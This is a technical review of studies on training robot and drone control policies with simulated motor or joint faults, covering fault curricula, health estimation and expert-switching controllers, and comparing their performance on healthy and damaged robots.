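With full motor power, training with power loss lowered the pass rate by 2.0 percentage points on rise time and 4.1 on offset, but raised it by 0.9 on overshoot. When motors lost power, it lowered the pass rate on all three measures, by 3.3 points on rise time, 2.6 on offset and 2.4 on overshoot. Perfect training could not lower the average return in both conditions, even with the extra input, because a network can ignore an input. Either the training fell short, or the pass rates don't track the return that the networks trained on.

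A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. PID1 comes with the Crazyflie, and PID2 is a more reactive version that the researchers designed. PID2 almost never passes the offset test because it takes 0.41 seconds on average to reach a target, and the test begins after 0.25 seconds. Power loss reduced its pass rate on the rise-time test by 12 points, compared with 3 points for the nominal-trained network. PID1 passed the rise-time test more often with a weak motor than with healthy ones, which is a good reason not to treat these pass rates as a direct measure of how well a drone flies.

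### How much a few points mean

The 100 test episodes contained about 30 targets each. If the outcomes were independent, the typical chance error on a pass rate of 94% would be about 0.4 points, much less than the differences in the table. Variation between trained networks is a larger source of uncertainty. Bernini and colleagues also list three SAC networks that trained only on a healthy drone but received different sets of inputs. In healthy flight, these networks scored 94.3% to 98.9% on rise time, 94.6% to 98.7% on offset, and 94.8% to 98.6% on overshoot. The fault-trained network's healthy scores all fall inside those ranges, so any loss in healthy performance from training with faults is no larger than the effect of the choice of inputs.

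Bernini and colleagues also picked the best networks from a very large pool, counting nine good controllers among about 5,000. When the best of many networks is picked by its test score, that score is usually partly luck. The nominal-trained network's healthy score is therefore probably somewhat too high, which would also exaggerate the loss in healthy performance from fault training. Such luck less easily explains why the fault-trained network did worse under faults, since picking a network for healthy flight gives it no such advantage there. Still, the comparison under faults uses only one selected network of each kind, so it gives no sign that fault training helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

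Bernini and colleagues found a similar result in a parallel experiment with wind, simulating gusts of up to 10 metres per second from random directions. The gust-trained networks received seven extra inputs covering the gust's strength and direction and the drone's own velocity. In calm air they did about as well as the nominal-trained networks. In gusts, the best of them did slightly worse than the nominal-trained SAC network on offset and overshoot. However, the nominal-trained network already passed 98.50% of the rise-time tests in gusts, 97.40% of the offset tests and 98.48% of the overshoot tests, so there was almost no room for gust training to improve the results.

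### Why fault training did not help

Missing information is an unlikely explanation, because the fault-trained network received the exact size of the power loss. This also weakens the case for a real conflict between conditions, since a network that receives this information can behave differently with a healthy motor and a weak one, if it is large enough to represent both behaviours.

Bernini and colleagues suggest that the nominal-trained network had in effect already been trained for faults. Training episodes began from a wide range of initial states, including states like those that a failing motor would produce. This is plausible for a controller of rotation rates, because a weak motor makes the drone rotate at the wrong rate, and the network constantly corrects wrong rates. But a network trained to recover from such states doesn't learn that motor 1 will stop responding above a certain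 command. The wide range of initial states could explain why fault training brought no gain, but not why it brought a loss. Retraining both networks from a narrow range of initial states would test the idea. If it is right, the nominal-trained network should do worse under faults, and the gain from fault training should rise.

The type of fault may matter too, since a cap affects only high commands. The Crazyflie has little power to spare. In PID2, the baseline thrust command is 48,500. If the motor scale runs to 65,535, the usual maximum for a 16-bit number, hovering takes about 74% of full command. A healthy motor can go 35% above its hovering command, while a motor capped at 80% can go only 8% above it. The cap makes no difference in a steady hover but can limit thrust during a quick turn.

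The tests seem to have involved mostly gentle turns. A target counts toward the scores only if it holds steady for half a second. Of the three classes of test signal that Bernini and colleagues define, only the easiest normally holds targets that long, and its targets stay within 0.2 radians per second, a third of the limit in training. Gentle turns fit the small drops in the rise time and overshoot scores, but not the 18-point drop in the nominal-trained network's offset score under the fault. That network's average offset rose from 0.12% of the jump to 17.63%, and the worst offset in an episode averaged 146%. It missed a minority of targets by a wide margin, so there appears to have been room for improvement. Some of those failures may have been physically unavoidable, and a specialist trained only at the 80% cap would help show how many.

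A policy that keeps reacting to the drone's actual motion can tolerate some loss of motor power without having trained for it. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a study of a shape-changing drone, multiplied the output of the four thrusters by 0.8, 0.9, 0.85 and 1.1. A learned policy that had never trained with such errors still recovered from considerable pushes, though from a much smaller range than with normal thrusters. A controller that planned its movements with a model of healthy thrusters failed almost every push test.

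The extra input may also have made learning harder, because a network has to learn how to use each input from limited experience. Bernini and colleagues found that adding inputs lowered performance on the healthy drone. An SAC network with three inputs passed 98.88% of the rise-time tests and 98.01% of the offset tests. With seven inputs that described the drone's state more fully, it passed 94.26% and 94.57%. These drops are as large as the differences that need explaining, so this explanation is plausible, even though the fault experiment added only one input.

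Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show that performance under a fault depends heavily on how the fault information enters the network. They simulated a small aeroplane in which the rudder or an aileron (a wing surface that controls roll) could jam. One policy received a description of the fault as ordinary inputs. In another, a small second network used the description to rescale the signals inside the main network. With a jammed rudder, the aeroplane strayed an average of 4.29 metres from its path under the first policy and 2.56 metres under the best version of the second. The improvement depended on the critic, a separate network that predicts future rewards during training. When the critic still received the fault description as an ordinary input, the second policy's average error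 was 5.33 metres, worse than the first's.

Marquis and Farhood point to gradient interference, a conflict between the training updates from different conditions, which can lead to an over-cautious policy or unstable training. They had no policy trained only on a healthy aircraft, so they couldn't measure how much training with faults reduced normal performance or improved faulted performance. A jammed rudder also changes an aircraft's handling far more than a mild cap on one motor's power does.

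Fault training can hurt performance even when the policy receives no extra input. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, the fault-randomized policy received no fault labels and still did worse than the nominal policy under certain faults. Both policies used SAC, with the same network architecture and optimizer settings.

Another possible cause, according to Bernini and colleagues, is that fault training made the rewards multimodal, so that they clustered around several values instead of one. A healthy drone can match most targets closely, but a drone with a weak motor may score poorly on the same target whatever commands the network gives. SAC improves its policy by following a critic's predictions, so the policy gets poor guidance if the critic can't distinguish low rewards caused by a weak motor from those caused by bad commands. Having the cap as an input should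 help the critic separate the two, but only once it has learned how the cap affects rewards. If this is the cause, more training or a better critic should shrink the gap.

*SmallSatSim* (2026) trained policies for a simulated thruster-driven robot in microgravity, with either normal dynamics or random variation in its thrusters and in outside disturbances. Each set-up used five seeds and the same amount of experience. Randomized training raised SAC's success rate from 88.0% to 96.6% when several disturbances occurred together, while PPO succeeded every time with either kind of training. The benefit therefore depended on the learning algorithm as well as on the conditions. The test under normal conditions was a single fixed episode, too little to detect a small drop in normal performance from randomized training.

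Under faults, the Crazyflie's average offset and average overshoot were also slightly worse with the fault-trained policy than with the nominal-trained one, and the average rise time was 0.12 seconds with both. Bernini and colleagues show example flights in which the fault-trained policy returned to its target sooner. The pass rates might not reflect such an advantage because they cover only the first half-second after each change of target, but a few flights can't outweigh the results from 100 episodes.

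### Noise-free training in video games

Researchers have seen a similar effect in a much simpler setting. For *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variants of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. In many of them, they added noise to the probabilities of what happens after each move, so a PacMan ghost might occasionally make a move that the normal rules forbid. They trained some agents in the normal game and others in the noisy one, then tested both in the noisy game. In several variants, the agents trained in the normal game scored higher. The name refers to tennis players, who might learn strokes faster indoors, away from the wind.

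Each agent kept a table of how good each move was in each situation and updated it over 1,000 games. Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents, so luck in a single training run can't explain the differences. With unlimited practice and a suitable learning schedule, agents trained in the noisy game should play it at least as well as agents trained without noise. With limited practice, noise can make it harder to tell a good move from a lucky one.

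Bono and colleagues also compared which moves the two groups of agents had tried in which situations. In an example where the agents trained on the normal game did better, both groups had explored almost the same combinations. In an example where those agents did worse, one group had tried many combinations that the other had not. Averages across PacMan and Pong variants showed the same tendency. This fits the idea that the Crazyflie's wide initial states may already take it through the situations that faults create, even in healthy training. If so, training with faults adds little new experience but still makes the feedback noisier.

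The analogy is limited because Bono and colleagues used tables rather than neural networks in their main experiments, and they caution that their results come only from games. Random noise also differs from a lasting fault because a network can't predict the next random event, whereas the fault-trained network had access to the size of its power loss and could have planned for it.

### Larger power losses in faster flight

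Fault training has worked much better when the fault is severe and the task is demanding. Not every recent drone study can show this. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025), for example, compares its method with a PID controller and a fault-free reference, but not with a learned policy trained only on healthy motors.

In *MAVEN* (2026), Zhou, Cao and colleagues trained simulated drones to fly through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. They trained one policy with only healthy rotors and another with one rotor losing up to 50% of its maximum thrust. The second policy followed the domain randomization approach of the drone-racing study *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025). Both policies had the same network architecture, reward and number of training steps. The researchers tested them on 100 random courses, with healthy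 rotors and at four levels of thrust loss.

The nominal-trained policy completed 69% of the courses at 30% power loss and 11% at 45%. The fault-trained policy completed more than 96% at every level up to 45%. At 45% loss, the fault gain is at least 85 percentage points, compared with a small negative gain on the Crazyflie.

The faults were larger than in the Crazyflie experiment, and the flying used far more of the drone's power. On a sharp turn-back course, a policy trained for this drone's normal weight spent 77% of the flight above 80% throttle. A weak rotor interferes with such flying almost constantly, while the Crazyflie's gentle changes in rotation rate may seldom reach the cap. This supports the idea that fault training had little to improve on the Crazyflie because the cap was mild, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

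The fault-trained policy was more reliable but somewhat slower than the nominal specialist. Zhou and colleagues also trained an adaptive policy that infers the drone's condition from its recent movements. The adaptive policy's completion times were closer to the nominal specialist's than the fault-trained policy's were.

A separate test with varying weight measured a similar loss. On the turn-back course, a specialist for the normal 330-gram drone finished in 1.67 seconds. With the same drone, a randomized policy, trained across many weights without being told which one it had, took 2.53 seconds. The adaptive policy, also trained across many weights, matched the specialist's 1.67 seconds. In that test, a single policy could handle many weights without losing speed at the normal one, which suggests that the randomized policy was slow mainly because it couldn't tell how heavy the drone was.

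## How the severity and order of training faults change a simulated walking robot

In a 2021 study by Okamoto and colleagues, the order in which a simulated walking robot trained on mild and severe faults made a large difference to its performance. When faults of every severity were mixed together throughout training, the robot did worse than one trained without faults, both with healthy legs and with a weak one. When training began with a dead leg and gradually restored the leg's strength as the robot improved, the robot did better in both conditions.

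### Six ways to train with a weak leg

The robot was the Ant, a standard test model in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It has a round body and four legs with two motors each. Its policy commands torque directly, so a leg with k = 0 goes limp. In an earlier paper, Okamoto and Kawamoto, in *Reinforcement Learning with Randomized Physical Parameters for Fault Tolerant Robots*, represented failures by adjusting the robot's physical parameters and randomizing them during training. The 2021 study weakened one randomly chosen leg per episode and compared six training schemes, all using PPO:

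| Scheme | Fault coefficient k during training |
|---|---|
| No faults | stays at 1 |
| Uniform | random, between 0 and 1.5 |
| Linear, easy to hard | falls steadily toward 0 |
| Linear, hard to easy | rises steadily from 0 |
| Adaptive, easy to hard | falls toward 0 as the policy succeeds |
| Adaptive, hard to easy | rises from 0 as the policy succeeds |

When k is above 1, the leg produces more torque than the policy commands. This isn't a typical motor fault, but the policy still has to control a leg that responds unexpectedly. Under the uniform scheme, a third of the episodes have a leg with k above 1, and another third have a leg at less than half strength.

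A curriculum is a training schedule that changes the difficulty over time. The usual advice is to start with easy tasks. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), for example, recommends progressively harder tasks for learning walking skills that would otherwise be very difficult to acquire. Okamoto and colleagues tested this advice by running each schedule both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

The linear schedules change k at a fixed rate, however well the robot is walking. The adaptive hard-to-easy schedule works as follows:

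1. Start with k at 0.
2. In each episode, pick a leg at random and multiply its output by the current k.
3. Update the policy with PPO and record the returns.
4. If the average return passes a threshold, raise k by a small step. Otherwise, keep training at the same k.
5. Repeat until training ends.

The easy-to-hard version instead starts at the high end of the range and lowers k. In either direction, the robot spends longer on the severities that are difficult for it.

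### Better performance in both conditions

Okamoto and colleagues tested each scheme with healthy legs (k = 1) and with one leg at a k between 0 and 0.5. Uniform training did worse than fault-free training in both tests, which gives it a positive nominal cost and a negative fault gain in the train-by-test grid. The adaptive hard-to-easy schedule did best in both tests, with a negative nominal cost and a positive fault gain.

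With perfect training, adding faults can't lower the average return under both the healthy condition and the training faults. Imperfect training is the more natural explanation for the uniformly trained policy's losses, because the adaptive schedule found policies that did better in both tests. But the tests covered only part of the range of k, so they can't rule out that the uniformly trained policy gained enough at the untested values to make up for its losses.

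Fault-free training also seems to have fallen short. It covered only the healthy robot, yet the adaptive hard-to-easy policies did better in that condition. Starting with a weak leg may have led training toward a better gait than fault-free training found. With five seeds per scheme, luck could also account for some of the difference.

### More reward for less walking

The robot trained on one of the schedules earned more reward than the one trained without faults but didn't walk as far. This is possible because, in the standard Ant task, the robot receives 1 point per step for keeping its body within a normal range of heights, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus some small penalties. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls.

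Consider three invented policies, ignoring the penalties:

| Policy | Speed | Steps before the end | Total reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 m/s | 400 | 800 | 20 m |
| Cautious | 0.3 m/s | 1,000 | 1,300 | 15 m |
| Motionless | 0 m/s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 m |

The cautious policy earns 500 more points than the bold one but covers 5 metres less. Even the motionless policy earns more than the bold one. Training with faults can make a policy more cautious because a weak leg makes falls more likely, and after a fall the robot stops earning points for staying upright. If the policy can't detect whether a leg is weak, it may keep the same cautious gait on a healthy robot, and a study that measured only reward would not show the lost distance.

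If the survival reward lets a robot pass the threshold mainly by staying upright, an adaptive schedule may change k before the robot has learned to walk well with the current fault.

Other reward choices can also produce overcautious gaits. In *TOLEBI*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, to walk with locked or unpowered leg joints. They rewarded it for following a normal walking motion even when a joint had failed. Without that reward, the humanoid adopted a very stable crouch that didn't transfer to the real robot. They also decided against rewarding it for lifting the damaged leg, as is done with four-legged robots, because a humanoid would then have to hop.

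In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion with Impaired Joints Using Random Joint Masking*, Kim, Shin and Kim (2024) instead switched off three rewards for a normal gait whenever a joint of their four-legged robot was impaired, because those rewards hindered learning to walk with the damage. A robot with three good legs can often find another stable gait, and has far more options than a humanoid with one good leg.

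### Why training with a dead leg can hurt

In a follow-up experiment, Okamoto and colleagues left out the severe faults and trained only on k from 0.5 to 1.5. Several schemes produced policies that walked better, even with an almost dead leg (k near 0), which this training never included. Ending training on a dead leg, however, made the robot walk worse.

At k = 0, commands to the weakened leg have no effect on the robot's movement, so any correlation between them and forward speed is a coincidence. PPO still adjusts the network in response to these coincidences, and the adjustments cancel out only over many episodes. Each episode weakens one of the four legs, so this happens to each leg in about a quarter of them. At k = 0.5, commands still have half their normal effect, so the policy can learn from the results.

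This may explain why the order matters. Later training can correct the harm done by uninformative episodes if they come first, but if they come last, the harm remains in the finished policy. The explanation is consistent with the follow-up, but Okamoto and colleagues did not test it directly.

### Forgetting

Neural networks can lose an old skill while learning a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, in puzzles about moving boxes, a network's success rate on puzzles with few boxes gradually fell as the curriculum added more boxes. A robot controller trained on increasingly severe faults could lose its ability to walk without faults in the same way.

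*Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proved that some forgetting is unavoidable when successive stages of a curriculum have different best solutions. The theorem is about training models on math problems, so it may not apply exactly to robots. Still, it suggests that forgetting should be worse when healthy and damaged robots need very different gaits.

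Forgetting can't explain all of the Ant results. A hard-to-easy schedule should make the robot forget how to walk with a dead leg, since it learned that first. Yet the adaptive version of that schedule did best even with severe faults. Forgetting explains the follow-up results even less well, because policies that had never trained below k = 0.5 had never learned to walk with a dead leg.

One way to look for forgetting is to save copies of the policy throughout training and test each one with and without faults. If healthy performance rises and then falls as the faults get worse, the policy has probably forgotten a gait it had learned. If healthy performance never rises, the policy never learned to walk well.

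A curriculum can reduce forgetting by returning to earlier tasks. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), agents learned to collect items in the video game Minecraft. When the curriculum focused only on tasks whose success rate was rising, the agents repeatedly lost and relearned skills. A second curriculum prevented this by also returning to any task whose success rate was falling.

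### Failed exploration

A policy may also fail to learn if the robot falls within a second whatever it tries, because its attempts all earn similar low returns and the training algorithm has little to learn from. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) compared a randomization range that widened as the policy improved with fixed ranges. The policy with the widening range learned much faster, and training took longer with wider fixed ranges. The researchers suspected that a hard enough task with a wide enough range would be impossible to learn from scratch.

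Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, varied the strength and speed limits of the motors in simulated four-legged robots, along with mass, friction, pushes and other physical properties. No motor failed completely. Training collapsed when they used the full, difficult ranges from the start.

Their own method widens the range of one group of properties at a time. After a period of training on the wider range, the policy must stay up for at least 85% of a full episode on average while following commands closely enough, and it must still do nearly as well on the previous range. If it fails either check, training restarts from the last successful policy with a smaller increase. Widening the motor range failed at about 4,500 training iterations, but the policy mastered a much wider range after further training.

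The second check guards against forgetting. Bai and colleagues examined 1,509 training phases to see which ones led to further progress. Of the phases that passed both checks, 86% led to further progress. Of those in which the robot stayed up and followed commands but got worse on the previous range, only 56% did, even though their episodes were slightly longer. Staying upright is therefore a poor measure of learning by itself, much as it was in the Ant's reward.

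These findings seem to support starting with easy conditions, but the Ant did best when it started with the hardest. The Ant's body may explain much of this difference. With one limp leg, it still has three working legs spread widely around a low body, so it can stay up and try different movements even at the start of training. A humanoid that starts with a limp knee may fall before it can learn anything.

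Training the simulated Ant robot without a fault first may help it adapt to one later, but the advantage is small and uncertain. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) tested this with an ankle that lost part of its range of motion. After 30 million steps with the fault, PPO policies that had kept their weights from healthy training reached average returns of 5,364 and 5,578, depending on whether they also kept their stored experience. Policies that started from scratch reached 5,158 and 5,249. The confidence intervals overlap, and the policies that kept their weights had also received more training in total.

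### Adding faults gradually

Most later fault curricula run from easy to hard. For example, Gravina and colleagues trained a 68 kg quadruped starting at k = 0.25 and lowered k in steps of 0.0125 whenever the robot followed commands well enough. Kim and colleagues varied which joint was faulty rather than the severity. Their method, Random Joint Masking, sets the torque and command of a randomly chosen joint to zero, so every fault is a complete joint failure.

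Training begins with a healthy robot. Once the average return passes a threshold, a knee joint fails in some robots. Later thresholds introduce failures of the hip joint that swings the leg forward and back, then of the one that moves it sideways. Kim and colleagues chose this order because they found that joints closer to the body caused more disturbance when they failed. Healthy robots and earlier faults stay in the mixture, and by the final stage all the conditions have equal shares.

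Kim and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, so their results show what each part contributed. They told a simulated robot to walk at 1 metre per second and measured the typical error in its speed. Each fault column below gives the average of their results for the front-left and rear-right legs.

| Training | Healthy | Dead joint | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
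| Faults | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Faults and a fault estimator | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Faults, estimator and curriculum | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Adding only faults to training more than halved the error with a dead joint but raised the healthy error by 0.06 metres per second. The estimator, which infers the state of the joints from recent movements, further improved performance under faults but doubled the healthy error compared with fault-free training. With the curriculum, the healthy error dropped to within about 0.02 metres per second of the fault-free policy's, and the error with a dead joint reached its lowest value.

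The last two rows are the most useful to compare because their policies had the same network design and inputs. The network trained without the curriculum could therefore have had low errors in all three conditions, but training didn't find such a policy. Most of the healthy performance lost in the third row must have come from imperfect training, and little from a real conflict between gaits. Kim and colleagues don't report variation between seeds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

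Kim and colleagues introduced the curriculum to prevent catastrophic forgetting, which normally occurs when training conditions change over time. The policies in the middle two rows had no sequence of stages, so conflicting updates from different faults, or a failure to learn a good healthy gait early on, would explain their poor results on the healthy robot better than forgetting.

Lee and colleagues found an even larger effect on their humanoid. They ran 4,096 simulated trials in each condition and counted a trial as a success if the robot stayed up for 20 seconds.

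| Training | Healthy | Locked joint | Power loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 98.9% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| Faults from the start, with an estimator | 52.4% | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| Faults added later, with an estimator and new rewards | 96.2% | 81.3% | 52.7% |

Introducing faults from the start cut the healthy success rate by 46.5 percentage points. The full method reduced that loss to 2.7 points while improving performance under faults. It trains only healthy robots until their episodes last more than 20 seconds on average, then gives faults to 90% of them. Because the full method, in the last row of the table, adds new rewards as well as this curriculum, the table can't show how much each contributed.

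In a separate test that removed only the curriculum, the average error in forward and sideways speed under faults rose from 0.083 to 0.202 metres per second, and the robot didn't lift its feet properly even without faults. This supports the view that the humanoid needs to learn a normal gait before it trains with faults.

### Order, exposure and network size

Robots that begin with healthy training, as in the work of Kim and Lee and their colleagues, get more healthy practice in total than robots that train with faults from the first episode, so part of the benefit of these curricula could come from the extra practice rather than the order of the faults. To isolate the effect of order, researchers could give every policy the same number of episodes at each severity and change only the sequence. Adding an identical period of mixed training at the end would then show whether the schedule has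 a lasting effect or mainly helps with whatever the robot practised last.

How much a policy trains with a fault also depends on when the fault starts within each episode. Gravina and colleagues put a fault in every episode but started it at a random time, so the robot is still healthy for half of its training time on average if no episode ends early. The share of episodes with a fault can therefore be a misleading measure of how much healthy practice a policy gets.

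The Ant experiment used small networks, which may have made it harder to learn several gaits at once. A larger network might do better with uniform training, and one with memory could detect which leg was weak and adjust the gait. The results also come from one robot in one simulator, and that robot doesn't necessarily fall when a leg goes limp. Repeating all six schemes with larger networks, and on a robot that falls more easily, would show whether starting with the hardest faults is useful beyond the Ant.

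## Comparisons of single policies, fault-informed policies and sets of specialists

A policy that receives information about which motor is weak can use one gait on a healthy robot and another on a damaged one, so it doesn't need a compromise gait. On a real robot, this information has to be estimated, and the estimate can be wrong or slow to arrive. In an October 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues found that training with faults usually helped a little by itself, but helped much more when the policy also received an estimate of each joint's health.

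### Estimating the health of each joint

Zhang and colleagues describe a robot's condition with one number per joint, h, which is the fault coefficient k under another name. The policy can't read h, so a small neural network called HealthNet estimates it:

1. At each step, HealthNet takes in the last ten observations, the ten commands that went with them, and the current observation.
2. It processes all of these together and outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each joint.
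3. The policy receives those numbers along with the current observation, and issues the next command.

HealthNet compares commands with the movements that follow, as the cart policy does at its second step. A joint that receives a command of zero behaves the same whether its health is 1 or 0.3, so the history contains little information about a joint the policy isn't using.

In the simulator, the true health values are available, and HealthNet trains to minimize its average squared error:

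health loss = average of (1/J) · Σ (ĥⱼ − hⱼ)²

where J is the number of joints, hⱼ is the true health of joint j and ĥⱼ is the estimate. Suppose a six-joint robot has one joint at 0.5, and HealthNet puts that joint at 0.7 and gets the others exactly right. The loss is 0.2² / 6, or about 0.007. Training adds a multiple of this loss to the usual losses for the policy and the critic. The policy works from HealthNet's estimates even during training, so it can learn to allow for their errors.

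### What the health estimate adds

The study compared three policies: a nominal baseline with no provision for faults, a policy trained with weakened joints but given no health estimate, and a policy trained with the same faults and given the estimate. The two fault-trained policies had the same learning algorithm, network size and training budget. In testing, each weakened joint had a health of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.

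The robots were Walker, a simulated two-legged figure with six joints; the four-legged Go2; the two-legged Cassie; and a Panda arm with seven joints. The scores, averaged over three seeds, are returns for the walking tasks and success rates for the arm's three tasks (the last three rows).

| Task | Nominal | Faults, no health estimate | Faults and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 633 | 642 | 776 |
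| Walker Run | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Walker Walk Backwards | 489 | 589 | 736 |
| Walker Run Backwards | 184 | 239 | 318 |
| Go2 Flat | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2 Rough | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie Flat | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie Rough | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| StackCube | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| OpenCabinetDrawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| PickSingleYCB | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

Fault training without the estimate raised the score on ten of the eleven tasks, and adding the estimate improved it more than fault training alone did on all eleven. On Walker Walk, fault training added 9 points and the estimate added another 134. In StackCube, where the arm stacks one cube on another, fault training alone lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues don't report the variation between seeds, so that drop could be due to chance.

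These averages come mostly from robots with several faulty joints. Of the 1,544 fault conditions for each Walker task, 1,280 have three of the six joints weakened, and only 48 of the 1,840 conditions for each Go2 task involve a single joint. On Walker, the health-informed policy's return was 29.8% higher than the nominal policy's with one weak joint and 62.1% higher with three. The single-joint figure is more relevant to a robot whose motors fail one at a time. The largest relative gain was on Cassie with six to eight weak joints, where the return rose from 3.94 to 40.50.

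The study doesn't show how much fault training reduces a healthy robot's performance on any of the eleven tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the four Walker tasks with healthy joints but left those runs out of the averages and reported no scores for them. Their Go2, Cassie and Panda tests included no healthy robots.

The health-informed policy failed to beat the nominal policy in 7.7% of the Walker conditions, 5.7% for Go2, 15.8% for Cassie and 18.2% for Panda. If most of these conditions were mild faults, the health-informed policy might also do slightly worse on a healthy robot, but severe faults that no policy could handle would not be evidence about healthy robots. Zhang and colleagues don't say which conditions they were.

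They also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured performance as a percentage of the full version's:

| Version | Performance |
|---|---|
| Full method | 100% |
| One health number for the whole robot | 82.3% |
| HealthNet kept, but policy doesn't receive its estimates | 74.6% |
| Weak joints removed from training | 70.1% |
| HealthNet removed | 65.4% |

A single number for the whole robot can show that something is wrong but not where, and it recovered only part of the benefit. Removing the weak joints from training lowered performance by 30 points, so a health estimate is of little use to a policy that was never trained with damage. HealthNet also can't learn much without weak joints in training, because the health values no longer affect how the robot moves.

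The nine-point gap between the 74.6% and 65.4% rows is harder to explain, because the policy receives only the current observation in both versions. HealthNet's training may have helped the policy indirectly, or the gap may be noise between runs. If it is noise, the difference between one health number and none is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The main comparison also does not separate the effect of the health estimate from the effect of memory. HealthNet gives the policy both a health estimate and ten steps of memory, and the fault-trained policy without HealthNet has neither. A policy that received the same ten-step history but was not trained to estimate health would show which of the two matters, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

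### Memory and privileged information

Privileged information is information that a simulator can provide but a real robot can't measure, such as the true health of a joint or the exact friction of the floor. Gravina and colleagues describe two common ways to use it. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first trains with all the information, and a student policy then learns to imitate it using only the robot's sensors. An asymmetric actor-critic trains in a single stage. The critic, which isn't needed after training, receives the privileged information, but the policy doesn't.

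In *DreamFLEX*, Lee, Nahrendra and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 in simulation with a network that uses recent observations to produce a general summary of the robot's situation and estimate which of its 12 joints are faulty. A version that kept the history and summary but had no fault estimate earned less total reward in training. This comparison comes close to separating memory from fault information, and it shows that memory alone doesn't account for the benefit of an explicit fault estimate, at least on this robot.

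The reward rose further when a small extra network used the fault estimate to rescale the summary than when the policy only received the estimate as another input. Marquis and Farhood found a similar effect in their simulated aeroplane.

Gravina and colleagues tested how much observation history a quadruped's policy needs. The critic compressed its privileged information into 32 numbers, and an extra loss trained the policy to reproduce them from its own recent observations, without an explicit fault estimate. They compared histories of one, two, three, five and seven observations, with five training runs for each. Going from one observation to two brought by far the largest improvement, and longer histories added little.

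The policy runs 50 times a second, so two observations span 0.02 seconds, which is apparently long enough to see whether a joint moved as commanded. HealthNet's ten steps may be more than it needs, though its task is harder because it must estimate the weakness of up to eight joints at once. Gravina and colleagues' robot had one faulty joint at a time, and its fault label was either healthy or faulty.

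They also trained an oracle, a policy that receives the privileged information directly. It did best, and their full method came closest to it. The oracle also received noise-free measurements of joint speeds, motor torques and foot contacts, so the remaining gap doesn't measure the benefit of perfect fault information alone. Every robot in their tests lost a motor after five seconds, and the reported scores cover only the time after that, so they don't measure how well the policies controlled a healthy robot.

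### One expert for each fault

A fault-informed policy still uses the same network weights in every condition. Another approach is to give each condition its own network and switch between them. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller for a Unitree Go2, with a specialist network, or expert, for each of four conditions: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs.

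A fault detector estimates the robot's current condition from its recent sensor history. A shared network condenses the current observations, and the expert for the detected condition turns the result into motor commands. Many mixture-of-experts systems train an additional network to weight the experts, but Turrisi and colleagues don't need one because the detector picks a single expert. Only that expert runs, so adding experts increases storage but not computation per step.

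The conditions require very different movements. A healthy Go2 trots, a robot with one failed leg has to shift its weight onto the other three, and one with two failed hind legs drags its body along the ground. Turrisi and colleagues adjusted the reward to match, for example by no longer rewarding a normal body height when two legs had failed.

Turrisi and colleagues compared the experts with a single network across 8,192 simulated robots. With no fault, the two controllers earned similar rewards. With one failed leg, the experts did better than the single network, and their advantage was largest with two failed hind legs. The results appear only as plots, so readers can only estimate the gap.

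The paper doesn't say whether the single network received the detected fault as an input. If it didn't, the experts' advantage could come from better information, separate networks, or both. Adding the detector's output to the single network's inputs would settle this.

The two controllers earned similar rewards without a fault, but neither was compared with a specialist trained only on a healthy robot, so both could have lost the same amount of normal performance. The experts' training also divided the robots about equally among the four conditions, so the healthy expert learned from only about a quarter of them. A specialist given the same total amount of training, all without faults, would have had about four times as much healthy experience.

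Turrisi and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller networks. Each policy had three hidden layers, with 128, 64 or 32 units per layer. Both controllers performed worse as the networks shrank, but the experts' performance declined less. The experts with 32 units per layer did about as well as the single network with 128.

Extra capacity is unlikely to explain that result. Four 32-unit experts have fewer weights in total than one 128-unit network, not counting the shared network, whose size isn't stated separately. The improvement more likely came from separating the gaits, or from the fault information that comes with choosing an expert.

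Training separate experts takes more data than training one network on all conditions. Each expert learns only from robots in its own condition, so its updates are noisier. Turrisi and colleagues compensated by simulating more than 16,000 robots at once, or about 4,096 per condition. At that rate, training one expert for the healthy Go2 and one for a fault in each of its 12 motors would take about 53,000 simulated robots, not counting experts for combinations of faults.

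A health estimate for each joint scales better than a set of experts. If each of 12 joints has five possible health levels, there are about 244 million combinations, which is too many for any set of experts to cover. Twelve numbers can describe any of these combinations. Whether a policy can act well on those numbers still depends on how similar the necessary gaits are.

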